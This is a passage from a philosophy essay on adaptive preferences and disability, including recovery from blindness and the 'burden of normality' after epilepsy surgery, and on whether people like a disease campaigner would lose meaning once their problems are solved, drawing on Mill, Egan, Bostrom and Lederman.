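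Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples are troubling, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are troubling. Two invented cases support his argument. A man who falls in love with the only single woman on his island has adapted to having very few options, but the marriage may be excellent, so adaptation isn't sufficient for something to be wrong with a preference. It isn't necessary either, because a rich woman who starves herself because she thinks she deserves it has a preference that is terrible for her, though she hasn't adapted to any shortage. If a hungry widow's contentment is troubling, the explanation must be some other fact, such as a false belief or her hunger.

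*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, a reply to Dorsey, identifies a mistake in reasoning behind some adaptive preferences: people change the meaning of the reasons they give for their new preference. The fox would be making this mistake if he used to call grapes "sour" only when they made him wince, and now uses the word for any grapes above his head. This may well be a mistake that only some adaptive preferences involve. But Beth's sister would have to find it in what Beth says about sight, because she couldn't infer it from the fact that Beth was blind when she formed her preference.

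Serene Khader distinguishes people whose values have been distorted from people whose circumstances force them to give up one good for another. As Begon reports, Khader thinks that Sen's widows may have been rational. A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat may care more about them than about herself, or may be counting on them to look after her later. Preferring her own hunger to theirs doesn't mean she prefers hunger to food. Begon gives the example of a woman who chooses genital cutting because she needs it to marry, and needs to marry to have an income and a place in society. Such a woman may reason well and still deserve better options.

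The distinction affects what a welfare maximiser should do. If Beth refuses the operation because she would lose her post as a braille teacher, the best response may be to guarantee her another job and ask again. If Owen wants the campaign to continue because he thinks nobody else will hire a man of fifty-four, he wants a salary, and a pension might satisfy him just as well.

### Poor guides to welfare and poor guides to justice

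Begon thinks writers on this subject have treated two ideas of adaptive preference as one. A preference is "well-being adaptive" if the person formed it irrationally and would be better off giving it up and getting what they then wanted. Both steps are needed, since a fox who comes to want the grapes but still can't reach them is only more frustrated. A preference is "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what people are owed, and such a preference may be rational.

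A kidnap victim who has grown attached to the kidnapper has a preference that is adaptive in both senses. The fox's preference is adaptive only in the first sense, because nobody owes him grapes. If Khader is right about the widows, their preference is adaptive only in the second sense. Their choices serve their interests as well as any choices could in a famine, but a government shouldn't conclude from them that widows need less food.

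Begon identifies preferences that mislead us about justice by asking whether people formed them without having had some central capability. Unlike Nussbaum, she doesn't require people to value the capability, only to have had it before they reject it. The test is about people's opportunities, so failing it doesn't imply that they reason badly. She thinks blind and deaf people usually pass, because blindness and deafness take away central capabilities mainly when society is badly arranged for blind and deaf people. Chronic pain and severe paralysis are different, because they take away central capabilities however society is arranged.

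Begon accepts an awkward consequence of this view. If a society had removed every socially caused disadvantage of deafness, it wouldn't owe deaf people a cure, even if one existed and some of them wanted it. A welfare maximiser would disagree, because a deaf man who longs to hear music could gain from a cure whether or not anyone owes it to him.

Begon notes that her distinction disappears for people who think that welfare alone settles what we owe one another. But they can still favour giving the widows more food, because a widow could then feed both her children and herself, and she would be better off by her own standards. Sen's objection is therefore damaging to someone who measures welfare by asking whether people are satisfied, but much less so to someone who asks what would make their lives go better.

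### Before and after adapting

Rosa Terlazzo adds that an adaptive preference can be good for someone from the standpoint of one time in her life and bad from the standpoint of another. Once an experience has transformed what a person wants, the life she has adapted to may be better for her than the alternative would now be, even if before the change she would have done better to take a different path. Terlazzo argues that both can be true on all the most widely defended theories of welfare.

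Suppose Beth lost her sight at twenty, when a treatment could have saved it. On invented scores out of 10, each later year would have been worth 7 if she had kept her sight, and 6 once she had adapted to blindness. By forty-five her work and habits all suit a blind life, so staying blind is still worth 6 a year, while having an operation to restore her sight and learning to use it would be worth 5 a year on average. She should therefore refuse the operation, even if she was afraid of blindness at twenty. But she should still have had the treatment then, and her contentment now wouldn't show that it would have been pointless.

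The operation would be a transforming experience. If Beth had it and later said she was glad, she too would have adapted to a life she couldn't easily leave. Similarly, as the last district clears, Owen may start telling colleagues that he was tired of camp beds anyway. That would be sour grapes in favour of solving the problem. Anyone who discounts adaptive preferences for keeping a problem should also discount adaptive relief at losing it.

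### Disability as a mere difference

Beth's sister assumes that blindness makes a life worse overall. In *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009), Barnes defends her mere-difference view against this assumption by comparing disability with being gay, which can make life harder in some areas. A gay man can't have a biological child with his partner, for example, and he may face prejudice. But many gay people value being gay and find that it makes their lives better overall. Barnes argues that a disability can also be a "local" harm, meaning a harm in one area of life, and still benefit the person overall.

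One of her examples is close to Beth's. The writer Rebecca Atkinson was slowly going blind from a disease, but was inclined to refuse a possible cure. She felt her other senses sharpen, and came to think of a blind life as different from a sighted one but not lesser. Unlike Beth, Atkinson knew what it was like to see, so her case shows that a preference for blindness needn't come from ignorance of sight. It is only one case, though, and a writer may get more out of an unusual experience than most people do.

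Barnes has two replies to the charge that such preferences are adaptive. Her first is that the charge is circular. She takes an adaptive preference to be an adjustment to something bad, so we can't call disabled people's preferences adaptive until we know that disability is bad overall. This seems right. Her second, less convincing reply is that the standard cases involve people wronging others through abuse, oppression or deprivation, whereas disability is a feature of a person. Nobody wronged the fox in the fable of the sour grapes, and villagers can learn to put up with hunger after a drought that nobody caused. Begon also rejects the second reply, because she thinks that a lack of central capabilities makes a preference suspect whatever caused the lack.

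Barnes thinks that disabled people's testimony about their own lives is fallible but still much better evidence than the reflections of people who have never been disabled. Surveys add the testimony of many more people to Atkinson's, though they have their own problems.

Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu have pressed a well-known objection to the mere-difference view of disability. If disability were only a difference, causing it would be permissible. But blinding people clearly isn't permissible, so disability must be worse than a mere difference.

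Barnes accepts that causing disability is generally wrong and denies that her view makes it permissible. She imagines a mother who is persuaded by the mere-difference view and doesn't vaccinate her child against polio, which leaves the child permanently disabled. Barnes agrees that the mother acted wrongly, because parents have a duty to protect their children from serious local harms, even when later benefits might outweigh them. The duty doesn't cover trivial harms, such as having to eat vegetables. Barnes thinks it doesn't always cover deafness either, since deafness needn't involve pain or much suffering. She holds that parents would have no obligation to prevent deafness in a society that fully accepted deaf people and met their needs, though many readers will find that hard to believe.

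A welfare maximiser can't use this reply, because Barnes says it depends on parents not judging each act by its consequences. A maximiser can instead point out that polio is painful and sometimes fatal, and that a sighted adult who goes blind has to rebuild a way of life. These reasons would make it wrong to blind an adult even if blind people's lives went just as well as other people's. But a newborn baby has no way of life to disrupt, so if blind lives go as well as sighted ones, a maximiser has to accept that painlessly blinding a baby, with no further bad effects on anyone, wouldn't reduce welfare. The objection still succeeds for anyone who is sure that this would harm the baby.

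### Two ways to be worse off

Beth and her sister may both be right. Stoner (2016), in *Ways to Be Worse Off*, begins with his own inability to perceive depth. He would take a cheap, safe treatment at once, because he is tired of walking into branches and missing keys that people throw to him. Yet he says that his life is no worse for the impairment. He thinks both statements are true because "worse off" has two meanings. It can mean facing more episodes of pain, frustration or annoyance, or it can mean having poorer prospects for the things that good lives usually contain, such as close relationships and absorbing projects.

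Stoner illustrates the second meaning with a forced choice. You must decide which of two strangers will live, and you want to save the one with the better prospects. Their medical records are alike except that one can't perceive depth. Stoner thinks this difference doesn't help you choose. The person without depth perception can't become a fighter pilot or a professional outfielder, but has more than enough other possibilities. He argues that much the same is often true of familiar, stable disabilities such as blindness, once we set aside the disadvantages that society adds.

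Those disadvantages can be very large. Stoner imagines a colony whose people whistle exact musical intervals to open doors, work lifts and unlock their phones. A tone-deaf person there would be as confined as a quadriplegic person is in our society. If much of what makes Beth's blindness a problem comes from how her town is set up, a maximiser could remove that part by changing the town rather than her eyes.

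Stoner uses his distinction to explain a dispute between Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Harriet McBryde Johnson, a lawyer and disability activist who used a wheelchair. Singer had asked how many wheelchair users would refuse a miracle drug that let them walk and had no side effects. Johnson denied that disabled people are worse off "in any meaningful sense", though she granted that they live with constraints nobody would choose. Stoner thinks Singer was talking about hassles and Johnson about the prospects for a good life.

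Stoner's distinction helps explain how Beth can admit that sight would save her trouble and still deny that her life is lacking. But a welfare maximiser must count hassles too. If blindness causes Beth ten minutes of irritation a day for the next thirty-five years, that adds up to more than 2,000 hours. Avoiding this would be a good reason to take Singer's drug, if it worked for eyes, but it may not justify an operation followed by a long period of learning to see. On Stoner's distinction, the operation would probably benefit Beth less than her sister imagines, so a smaller loss could outweigh the gain. Stoner also doubts that any single theory can cover both ways of being worse off. If he is right, the instruction to maximise welfare is incomplete until someone specifies how to weigh hassles against goods such as friendship.

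### Turning the suspicion around

Beth's sister has always been able to see, and she dreads going blind. She has never taught braille or crossed a town by sound. Her preference for sight formed without her noticing, and she has never tried the alternative. If those facts make Beth's preference suspect, they make her sister's suspect too. Begon thinks almost everyone has some preferences whose real reasons are hidden from them. She points out that a hearing person's preference for the music they grew up with may be adaptive, just as a deaf person's preference for a life without music may be.

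The sister could answer that her preference happens to be correct because sight is valuable, but she would then be relying on the value of sight, not on how either preference arose. Singer's question about the drug has a similar difficulty. He takes disabled people's wish for a cure as evidence that disability makes life worse. That is reasonable, but anyone who accepts this evidence can't then dismiss people who would refuse the drug merely on the grounds that they have adapted to using wheelchairs.

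Adaptiveness is therefore a reason to examine a preference, but not enough reason to ignore it. Limited options sometimes give people false beliefs or leave them choosing the least bad of several bad things. Beth's sister can check for both by asking whether Beth has an accurate idea of what the surgeon can do, and whether she would still refuse if her job were safe. If the refusal depends on a mistake or on fear of losing her income, that needs attention, and Beth may then choose differently. If she still refuses, her preference deserves as much weight as her sister's would in the same position. It counts in full on a desire theory, and on other theories it is strong but fallible evidence that she is better off as she is.

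Owen's wish to go on fighting the disease deserves the same treatment. Twenty-eight years of work shaped it, as long careers shape what most people want, but that is no reason to discount it. If he still has it after answering questions about his pension and his prospects, it counts in full as one man's preference, and so does each patient's preference to be well.

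## Thought experiments about running out of problems to solve

Owen can only guess how he will feel when the last patient recovers. John Stuart Mill made a similar guess about himself in the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, and it began the worst winter of his life.

### Mill's question

In his *Autobiography* (1873), Mill recalls that for nearly five years he had wanted to reform the world. He had congratulated himself on choosing an aim that he could always advance and never complete. Then he asked himself whether he would be very happy if every reform he hoped for came about at that instant, and he knew at once that he wouldn't. He had expected all his happiness to come from pursuing this aim, and now that it had lost its charm, he felt he had nothing to live for.

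Mill kept working out of habit, and gave speeches that he could hardly remember later. Within about six months he was reading the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel, who as a boy had promised his bereaved family that he would be everything to them. Mill wept, and was relieved that he could still feel something. He slowly began to enjoy books, conversation and sunshine again.

Mill concluded that people are happy only if they aim at something other than their own happiness. This could be the happiness of others or the improvement of mankind, but he thought an art or a pursuit would also do, if followed for its own sake. A pianist, for example, doesn't need anyone to be ill or oppressed. So Mill's conclusion gives Owen a reason to care about something besides himself, but no reason to want a problem.

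Mill also feared that if reformers succeeded in making everyone free and comfortable, people's pleasures, "no longer kept up by struggle and privation", would stop being pleasures. Reading Wordsworth's poems in the autumn of 1828 persuaded him otherwise. The poems gave him a joy that had nothing to do with struggle, that anyone could share, and that social progress would increase.

This is weak evidence that success makes reformers unhappy. None of the reforms had happened, and by his own account Mill was already in a mood in which he enjoyed nothing. Someone in that mood is likely to predict that nothing would please him, so Mill's answer may have been a symptom of his low spirits as much as a cause. While recovering, he was also tormented by the idea that composers would run out of tunes, so his fears about the future weren't all reliable.

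Mill's report shows that someone can stake his whole happiness on a cause and then feel no joy at the thought of winning. His recovery is slightly more informative, since he didn't need a new evil to fight. But he recovered in a country that still needed plenty of reform, and he went back to campaigning for it, so he never had to live on poetry alone in a world where the reforms he wanted were complete.

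### Taking up a cause for one's own good

Mill's lesson is hard to follow deliberately. People with a purpose in life tend to report being happier, so unhappy people are sometimes told to find a cause. Suppose Owen joined the campaign at twenty-six for that reason. If he wanted only the satisfaction of helping, a useless campaign that he believed in would have satisfied him as much as one that cured people, and he would have had a motive not to check which kind he had joined. He would also still have been preoccupied with himself, treating the patients as a means to his own happiness. People with a purpose beyond themselves usually start with a problem. They notice, for example, that children are falling ill, they care, and they look for something that would help.

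This objection doesn't apply to everyone who starts with a selfish motive. Owen could have joined to cheer himself up, then come to genuinely care about the patients once he had met them. But it matters whether he wants the disease to end or wants to go on fighting it.

Today there are always more sick people, so the difference rarely shows. It would show if a new technology removed nearly every serious problem at once, because an altruist might then run out of people to rescue. If a purpose makes people happier, he may be less happy without one. One could reply that he should be delighted, and that any decent person would sooner die than ask for more victims just to keep busy. His unhappiness is also slight beside that of a mother watching her child die, which is a good reason not to keep the victims, but he may still have lost something. Most people would also want a good future to preserve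 concern for others, and it would be a pity if solving these problems made it obsolete.

A better reply is that he could care about more than himself even if there were no victims. Altruists now think mostly about victims because so many people are in such serious trouble. If nobody were, there would still be friends and family to care about, as well as knowledge, art and freedom. There would no longer be emergencies in which it doesn't matter which person or machine acts, so long as one acts quickly.

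This seems right about what would be worth caring about, but it doesn't show that Owen, at fifty-four, could come to care about painting or local history as much as he has cared about the campaign.

### The victory and the victors

*Border Guards* (Egan 1999), a science-fiction story, is set in a future where people no longer age and nobody can cause anyone else physical pain. Margit, who is more than seven thousand years old, remembers the time before this. When she and her friend Grace were twenty-two, a murderer held and tortured them for six months. While still captive, they resolved to make such things impossible if they survived.

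The two friends used to laugh at people they called "tragedians", who complained that the coming age would have no martyrs, saints or revolutionaries. Margit admits that there would never be another Gandhi or Mandela, and that this was a loss of a kind. She suspects that some great leaders would have condemned humanity to endless misery as a backdrop for endless heroism, but "the down-trodden themselves had better things to do". She also thinks that dying for a cause can be noble only if it is noble for the cause to succeed, and that anyone who believes travelling is better than arriving shouldn't set out.

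A worthwhile victory can still be bad for some of the victors, though Margit is right about what makes a struggle worthwhile. Grace helped to discover the physics that gave everyone room to live. Once rape and torture had become impossible and poverty was vanishing, everything that remained seemed trivial to her, and she decided that she was a tragedian after all and killed herself.

Grace is fictional, so she can only illustrate the possibility, and her case is unclear for the same reason as Mill's. The reader can't tell whether she died because she had no struggle left or because of what the murderer did to her. Margit, who had been through the same ordeal, says she would have followed Grace if she had stayed among people who lived in the past. Margit survives, and at the end of the story the players in her weekly game stop the match and ask to hear about her life.

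### Games

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that games could give people a purpose if nothing needed doing. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. The player must have a goal and willingly give up an easier way of reaching it for the sake of the activity. Owen is playing a game if he leaves a working jeep behind and walks six miles to a well to see whether he can manage it, but not if he walks because floods have washed out the road.

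Under this definition, games would survive because wealth and technology can remove the obstacles that people have to overcome, but not the ones they choose. Games can supply the difficulty that achievement requires without anybody being ill or poor. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), an essay about a future without work, Lederman prefers to call them "artificial projects", because the definition covers much more than chess and bridge. He counts the race to the South Pole between Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott as one. Some people now fly to Antarctica and ski only the last degree of latitude.

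One reader of the essay objected that most people can't find real meaning unless they accomplish something that matters beyond a game. Lederman answered that people of all kinds get meaning from hobbies, and that academics may be worse at it than most because they love their jobs. Neither had evidence about how many people games would satisfy. But the reader did identify a difference between chess and Owen's work, since nobody stays ill because he loses a game. If he wants his work to have consequences that serious, chess can't replace it.

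He would also miss being needed, but games can supply that. In Egan's story, a man called Jamil comes to a match only to watch, but one team has lost a player and everyone begs him to join in. The need is artificial, but it is still a need, and he would disappoint his friends by going home.

### A world where effort is never needed

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what humanity would do if it solved its problems, much as one might ask what a greyhound would do if it caught the mechanical lure. He supposes that people safely develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and use it well. Human effort would then serve no practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality".

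According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work. Owen would lose his job, but he would still have to exercise to keep fit and study to learn a language. Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy hobbies, nature, art and conversation could largely solve this problem. In "deep redundancy", Owen wouldn't need to make an effort even to improve himself. Tiny robots could keep him fit while he slept, and an AI could edit a new language into his brain. Lederman reports that Bostrom also suggests loving parents might leave child-rearing to robots, which would never lose their patience.

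Bostrom still thinks life could go very well. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* arranges Bostrom's suggestions as answers to increasingly strict demands. The table lists them beside some doubts, several of them Alexander's.

| What someone might demand | What Bostrom suggests | A doubt |
|---|---|---|
| More than pleasure that a machine produces directly in the brain | Appreciating art and the truths of science | Over a very long life, people might run out of either |
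| Something that doesn't run out | Small, repeatable pleasures such as a cup of tea | These seem too slight to be a purpose |
| A chance of failing | Sports and climbs, without the easier methods | Computers might predict every result |
| Making a difference to someone | Somebody else vows to be sad unless one succeeds | The need exists only because someone created it |
| Doing what nobody else can do | Religious rituals, or honouring a dead relative's wishes | Perfect knowledge might leave no room for faith |

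Ann's vow to be miserable unless Ben climbs Everest creates a problem to give him a purpose, and his climb then makes a real difference to her. Unlike an official who releases a new parasite to keep Owen busy, Ann risks only her own happiness and has agreed to it. But she will be miserable if Ben fails, so a welfare maximiser would look for an arrangement that risks less unhappiness. Alexander finds the vow gimmicky and mentions a more natural option, which is to play in a competition that one's community cares about. This doesn't require anyone to promise to suffer, though the spectators may be disappointed.

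Dead relatives' wishes are more promising. If a woman wanted her grandchildren to remember her, no machine can do it for them, so they are needed without anyone having to be ill or in danger. A hedonist would say they can't benefit her now that she is dead, but on some desire theories they can.

Bostrom also mentions places where the machines wouldn't rescue a climber who fell. Alexander wonders what would happen if the climber changed his mind while he lay dying. Such places would restore real danger by letting some people die unnecessarily, and a maximiser would have to show that the danger was worth those deaths.

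Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom doesn't reach definite answers. Bostrom suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning, but he has no account of how to weigh them against meaning. A welfare maximiser needs such an account to decide whether the exchange is good.

The same complaint applies to Bostrom's theory of meaning. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but points out that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. According to Thaddeus Metz, a leading writer on the subject, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and people whose efforts are wholly redundant can't do that. Bostrom's theory also allows for meaning in loving and appreciating what is good. If Bostrom is right, Owen could live meaningfully by being glad that the villagers are well, whereas on Metz's view he has to have contributed something.

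Hammerton adds that many readers will think the question too remote to worry about. Early in Deep Utopia, Bostrom replies that extreme cases can reveal what we value, as a particle accelerator reveals what matter is made of, but Hammerton regrets that he never returns to the point. The comparison is only partly apt. The book does separate being happy from being useful, which are mixed together in ordinary unemployment. But it produces only readers' reactions, not measurements, and readers may be as mistaken about a life nobody has lived as healthy people often are about life on dialysis.

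### When machines make the discoveries

The philosopher Lederman has had fits of dread since the release of ChatGPT. He grew up thinking that discovery was one of the best things in a life, and he fears that machines will make all the discoveries. If discovery is good in itself, people would lose that good for ever once machines had mapped every territory, because an explorer can't be the first to see a place that has already been seen.

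Lederman now thinks that being the first to discover something doesn't matter. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin and saved an enormous number of lives. If it turned out that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, we wouldn't think that Fleming's life had gone any worse. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, such as the joy of making it, the understanding it gives and the problems it solves.

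The example shows less than he needs. The alien never told anyone, so Fleming's work still saved lives. In the future that Lederman dreads, the machines would share their discoveries, and a human who later made the same ones would save nobody. Fleming's successors would still have the joy and the understanding, but not the part of his achievement that people most admire. The example therefore shows that the loss is mainly one of usefulness, but it doesn't remove the loss.

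Lederman uses "service" for work that meets other people's significant needs and wants. He thinks that service is good in itself for the person who does it, so a world with no necessary work would lack something valuable. But he denies that such a world would be worse overall, because people would still have love, friendship, art and their artificial projects. He also points out that many people dislike their work. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, who had left a factory job in Sichuan, wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice", which appealed to many overworked young Chinese people.

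Lederman can't imagine a stranger narcissism than regretting the end of other people's suffering because it takes away one's chance to be a hero. That criticism is fair to someone who would keep the patients ill, but it would be unfair to Owen if he was merely sad. Lederman says that people can reasonably grieve for something when they know they are better off without it. In the Italian valley where his wife's parents live, young people no longer speak the local dialects, which have words for every stage in preparing a chestnut. The old people mourn what is disappearing, but they don't want to go back fifty years, to when they couldn't be sure of a meal. Owen could grieve for the campaign in the same way without wishing that any patient were ill again.

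Lederman expects the loss to fall on people like himself, who learned to take pride in useful work, and he expects their grandchildren to know how to live without it. If he is right, society will suffer the loss only during a transition, which ends when the last people who feel it die. That is little comfort to those people, and Lederman still has fits of dread even though he accepts his own arguments.

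### Needing a problem or being needed

None of these people depended on a particular problem. Mill wanted every reform he could think of. Grace set out to make violence impossible, ended up working on overcrowding instead, and lost heart only when nothing left seemed serious. Lederman would miss useful work in general. They seem to have wanted to be needed, or to take part in something important, and many different problems would have let them do that.

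We can change Owen's case to test whether he depends on the disease or on being needed. Suppose the disease continues for another ten years, but a computer program traces every outbreak faster than he can, so nobody needs him. Or suppose the disease ends, and the next day a school in one of the villages asks for him because he is the only available teacher who speaks both local languages. If he would be miserable in the first case and content in the second, he depends on being needed, not on the disease.

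People also differ in how they react when a machine overtakes them. The Go champion Lee Sedol retired after losing to a Google program, saying that his world was collapsing, though the game hadn't changed. But chess is more popular than ever, more than twenty years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov. Most chess players were never the best in the world, so they lost less than Lee did. This suggests that people who define themselves by being the best, or the only one who can help, have the most to lose when something better comes along.

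People can be needed without anything as bad as a disease. A child may want her father to read to her even if a robot reads better. Lederman thinks the value of helping one another in small ways could outweigh a machine's greater efficiency. The campaign needed somebody who could trace outbreaks, and it would have replaced Owen with anyone who did it better. People who love him want him in particular, so he is harder for them to replace.

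Someone used to saving lives may not find a life devoted to family, art and games enough. Lederman says he wouldn't know how to be proud of such a life. If Owen can feel needed only when lives are at stake, he depends on other people being in danger, though not on this danger in particular. The thought experiments show that such a person is possible, but not how common such people are or whether they would change with time.

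### Being glad of what one's life was built on

If Owen is glad to have lived the life he did, does he also have to be glad that people caught the disease?

R. Jay Wallace's book *The View from Here* (2013) gives a reason to think so. In *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), Wallace defines affirmation as preferring that something in the past happened as it did, and "all-in regret" as preferring that it hadn't. Both resemble intentions, because the person would have acted on them if they could, so nobody can have both towards the same thing. He argues that we usually affirm the people we love and the projects we are devoted to, along with whatever was necessary for them. A woman who had a child much too young can't regret conceiving, because the child she loves wouldn't exist otherwise.

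Wallace argues that, by this reasoning, scholars who love their work may have to affirm the unjust inequality that pays for universities. Anyone who loves a person whose ancestors met only because of a war may have to affirm that war. Wallace calls his conclusion a modest form of nihilism, because it implies that ordinary attachments commit us to affirming things that don't deserve it.

Being glad about something doesn't always extend to being glad about what made it possible. We can admire firefighters for rescuing a family and still wish there had been no fire. But Owen is in the position of the firefighters themselves. Thomas Nagel, reviewing *The View from Here* in the London Review of Books in 2014, points out that firefighters' professional lives would have no meaning if there were never any fires, so perhaps they can't regret fires without reservation.

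Lenman (2016), in *La Révolution est un bloc?*, suggests one answer to this difficulty. Suppose you have been selling drugs to his teenage son. He finds out and rushes out to confront you, and moments later a gas leak blows up his house. He is alive only because you sold the drugs. He can be glad to be alive and still deplore what you did, because he can wish that something else had got him out of the house.

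This reply works well where the dependence is causal. Owen can be glad of his friends and wish he had met them on a fishing boat. The reply doesn't work for the fight itself, because nobody can fight a disease that never existed. He can only wish for a different life with no disease and something else worth doing, and he may find he can't sincerely wish for that.

Owen may not have to affirm the disease to be glad of what he did about it. Wallace (2016), in *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*, concedes that a person could affirm everything conditionally, being glad of what he loves, given how things were, without taking a view on whether they should have been that way. Wallace knows of no argument that this attitude is incoherent, and says only that people don't usually feel this way about what they love. Nagel proposes a "statute of limitations", under which we take much of the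 world we didn't create as given and affirm or regret only what follows from there. The disease was infecting villagers long before Owen arrived, so he can treat it as given and be glad of his response to it.

Even if Wallace is right and Owen can't regret the disease, this wouldn't justify prolonging it, because being glad of something afterwards doesn't justify it. If a friend breaks a promise to drive you to the airport and the plane you miss crashes, you will be glad he broke it, but he still shouldn't have. Wallace also thinks people can be glad of their own disability, because of the life they built around it, and still choose for their children not to have it. Similarly, Owen can affirm the disease as part of his past and still want nobody to catch it in the future.

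Owen also cannot argue for a few more years of the campaign on the grounds that he would be grateful for them later. Lenman imagines a society in which people marry without having met and almost always come to love each other. A man there who is thinking of marrying Bertha knows that he would probably be glad he did. But he would probably be just as glad to have married someone else, so his future love is no reason to choose Bertha. Similarly, if the disease ends and Owen becomes a teacher, he may well grow attached to his pupils and be glad that the disease ended when it did.

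Owen's attachment to the past doesn't require new patients either, because eradication can't take away the twenty-eight years. Only his wish to go on fighting requires people to keep falling ill. Wallace worries that people who fight injustice come to define themselves by the conditions they oppose. According to the review of *The View from Here* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he neglects how much such people look to the future and to what they can repair. If Owen sees his work as repair, he can be proud when it is no longer needed.

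Wallace's discussion of the painter Gauguin shows what Owen would risk by trying to delay that day. In a version of the story that the philosopher Bernard Williams made famous, Gauguin abandons his family to paint in Tahiti and succeeds. According to Nagel's review, Wallace thinks Gauguin should feel deeply ambivalent, because the people he wronged still have a claim against him, however good the paintings are. Owen hasn't wronged the villagers by building his life around their illness, but he would wrong them if he slowed the campaign to keep his post. They would then have a complaint against him, however much he valued the extra years.

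## Patients whose long-standing condition was removed

Surgeons have given sight to a few people very like Beth. The best known is S.B., the subject of Gregory and Wallace's *Recovery from Early Blindness* (1963). He was born in 1906, lost his sight at about ten months, and received corneal grafts after fifty years of blindness.

### Sight after decades of blindness

Before the operation, everyone thought S.B. was cheerful and rather dominant. He grew vegetables in rows marked with string, went on long cycle rides with a friend's hand on his shoulder, and installed a coke stove in his shed. Gregory and Wallace spent a day at his home six months after the operation and felt that "he had lost more than he had gained". He could now recognise friends across the pub at fifteen feet and cross roads with some confidence, but he was obviously depressed. He found the world drab and sometimes didn't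 bother to turn on the light at night.

Some of his distress came from the limits of his sight. He badly wanted to drive, and he could read only a few simple words. He could still find his way without using his eyes, and could detect houses and doors from the echo of his footsteps, but he had lost his pride in these skills. While everyone could see that he was blind, installing his stove was a triumph. Now he was a sighted labourer whose workmates teased him because he couldn't read, and his earlier achievements seemed paltry to him. On Bradford's account of achievement he was wrong about that, because installing the stove had been just as difficult whatever happened later, but the mistake still made him miserable.

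His physical health also failed. In December 1959 his wife wrote that he had been off work for six weeks with shingles and nerve pain. She added that a Mr Hirtenstein was very pleased with the condition of S.B.'s eyes, and that S.B. was "very disappointed about everything". He died the following August. Pain must have made his last months worse, though Gregory and Wallace say his crisis began when he left hospital. His wife also blamed cruelty that both of them had suffered years before they met.

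The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a similar patient in his New Yorker article *To See and Not See* (1993), changing his name to Virgil and altering some details. Virgil had been almost blind since early childhood. He worked as a massage therapist at a YMCA in Oklahoma, which also provided his house. His fiancée wanted him to have his cataracts removed, his mother opposed it, and he had no preference. Surgeons operated on both eyes in the autumn of 1991.

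Virgil's retinas were badly damaged, his eyes kept losing whatever he was looking at, and his brain had trouble making sense of shapes. In a supermarket everything "ran together", and he had to go out and close his eyes. Better vision would have spared him some of this. But when he gave massages, he was slightly disgusted by blemishes on skin that had always felt smooth, and sharper sight would have shown him more of them. He could shut his eyes while he worked, and did. He was also afraid that people would expect him to throw away his cane, drive a car and find a sighted person's job, and shutting his eyes didn't change what they expected.

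Seeing also gave Virgil pleasure. He loved the colours of passing cars, and at Christmas he was delighted to see his mother and the family farm. In February he collapsed with pneumonia. His lungs never recovered properly, he lost his job and his house, and he went blind again, probably because his retinas had been short of oxygen. Sacks calls this second blindness a gift, because it let Virgil return to the world of touch. Virgil may not have thought of it as one. He said only, "These things happen", and he was enraged, partly at having been pushed into a struggle to see and partly at losing what that struggle had promised.

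Mike May, an American businessman blinded by an explosion at the age of three, regained sight in one eye in 2000. He saw colour and movement well but had trouble recognising faces. He already had a successful career as a blind man, and he went on using a guide dog. His new sight therefore had to replace less of his old life than S.B. had hoped his own sight would.

Similar crises appear in much older records. In 1777 a patient of Mesmer's told her father she had been happier blind and would go back to blindness at once if her uneasiness was going to last. Beer, who reported on operations between 1783 and 1813, found that his patients soon became gloomy and avoided company "for a time". He suspected that their pride was hurt because they were suddenly far behind other people their age.

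These cases can't show how common such crises are. According to Sacks, the ophthalmologist Alberto Valvo knew of no more than twenty such cases in ten centuries, and doctors may be more likely to write up the strange or tragic ones. Some of Valvo's own patients took great joy in learning to see. In a later encyclopaedia entry, *blindness, recovery from*, Gregory adds that not every reported patient found learning to see extremely hard. He also says that early cataract operations disturbed the optics of the eye so much that patients couldn't have had a useful image until it healed. Blurred vision may therefore explain some of the gloom in the old records. Corneal grafts like S.B.'s give an adequate image much sooner, so this explanation is less convincing for him.

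### The burden of normality

Epilepsy surgery provides more cases. In an anterior temporal lobectomy, surgeons remove the front part of one temporal lobe to stop seizures that start there. By the early 1990s, about 115 patients of the Australian neurologist Peter Bladin had had this operation, and he drove around the country to see how they were. His colleague Sarah Wilson described the trip in an interview with the International League Against Epilepsy (ILAE). Most of the patients had stopped having seizures, but many were struggling, and some had thought of killing themselves. Bladin called their difficulty the "burden of normality".

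Wilson, Bladin and Saling (2001), in *The "burden of normality"*, sorted these difficulties into four groups. Baertschi, Flores Alves Dos Santos and colleagues (2019), in *The Burden of Normality as a Model of Psychosocial Adjustment*, summarise them as follows:

- Psychological difficulties include grief for the lost illness, regret for the years it took, and an urge to prove that one is now normal.
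- Behavioural difficulties are doing too much or avoiding things.
- Affective difficulties are changes of mood, such as anxiety, depression or euphoria, and sometimes psychosis.
- Sociological difficulties arise when couples, families and colleagues have to change their roles.

On this model, whether a patient struggles depends largely on what the patient expected from surgery and whether he or she can give up the role of a sick person. Someone who has had seizures since childhood may never have lived alone or held a job. After the operation, her family tells her she is better and should get on with her life, but she has had no practice at living independently. Wilson told the ILAE that some patients missed their epilepsy like an "old friend". Others tried to make up for lost time, stayed up too late, stopped taking their medicine, and had seizures again.

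Much of this dependence is causal. Epilepsy had brought these patients attention and excused them from some of the demands on other adults, but they might get company or help in other ways. *Suicidality in Patients With Epilepsy* points out that some patients also live on social assistance, which they are likely to lose once their seizures stop, though they may have no training for a job. A government could prevent that loss by continuing the payments for a few years. Missing an "old friend" is harder to remedy, because some patients felt that epilepsy was part of who they were.

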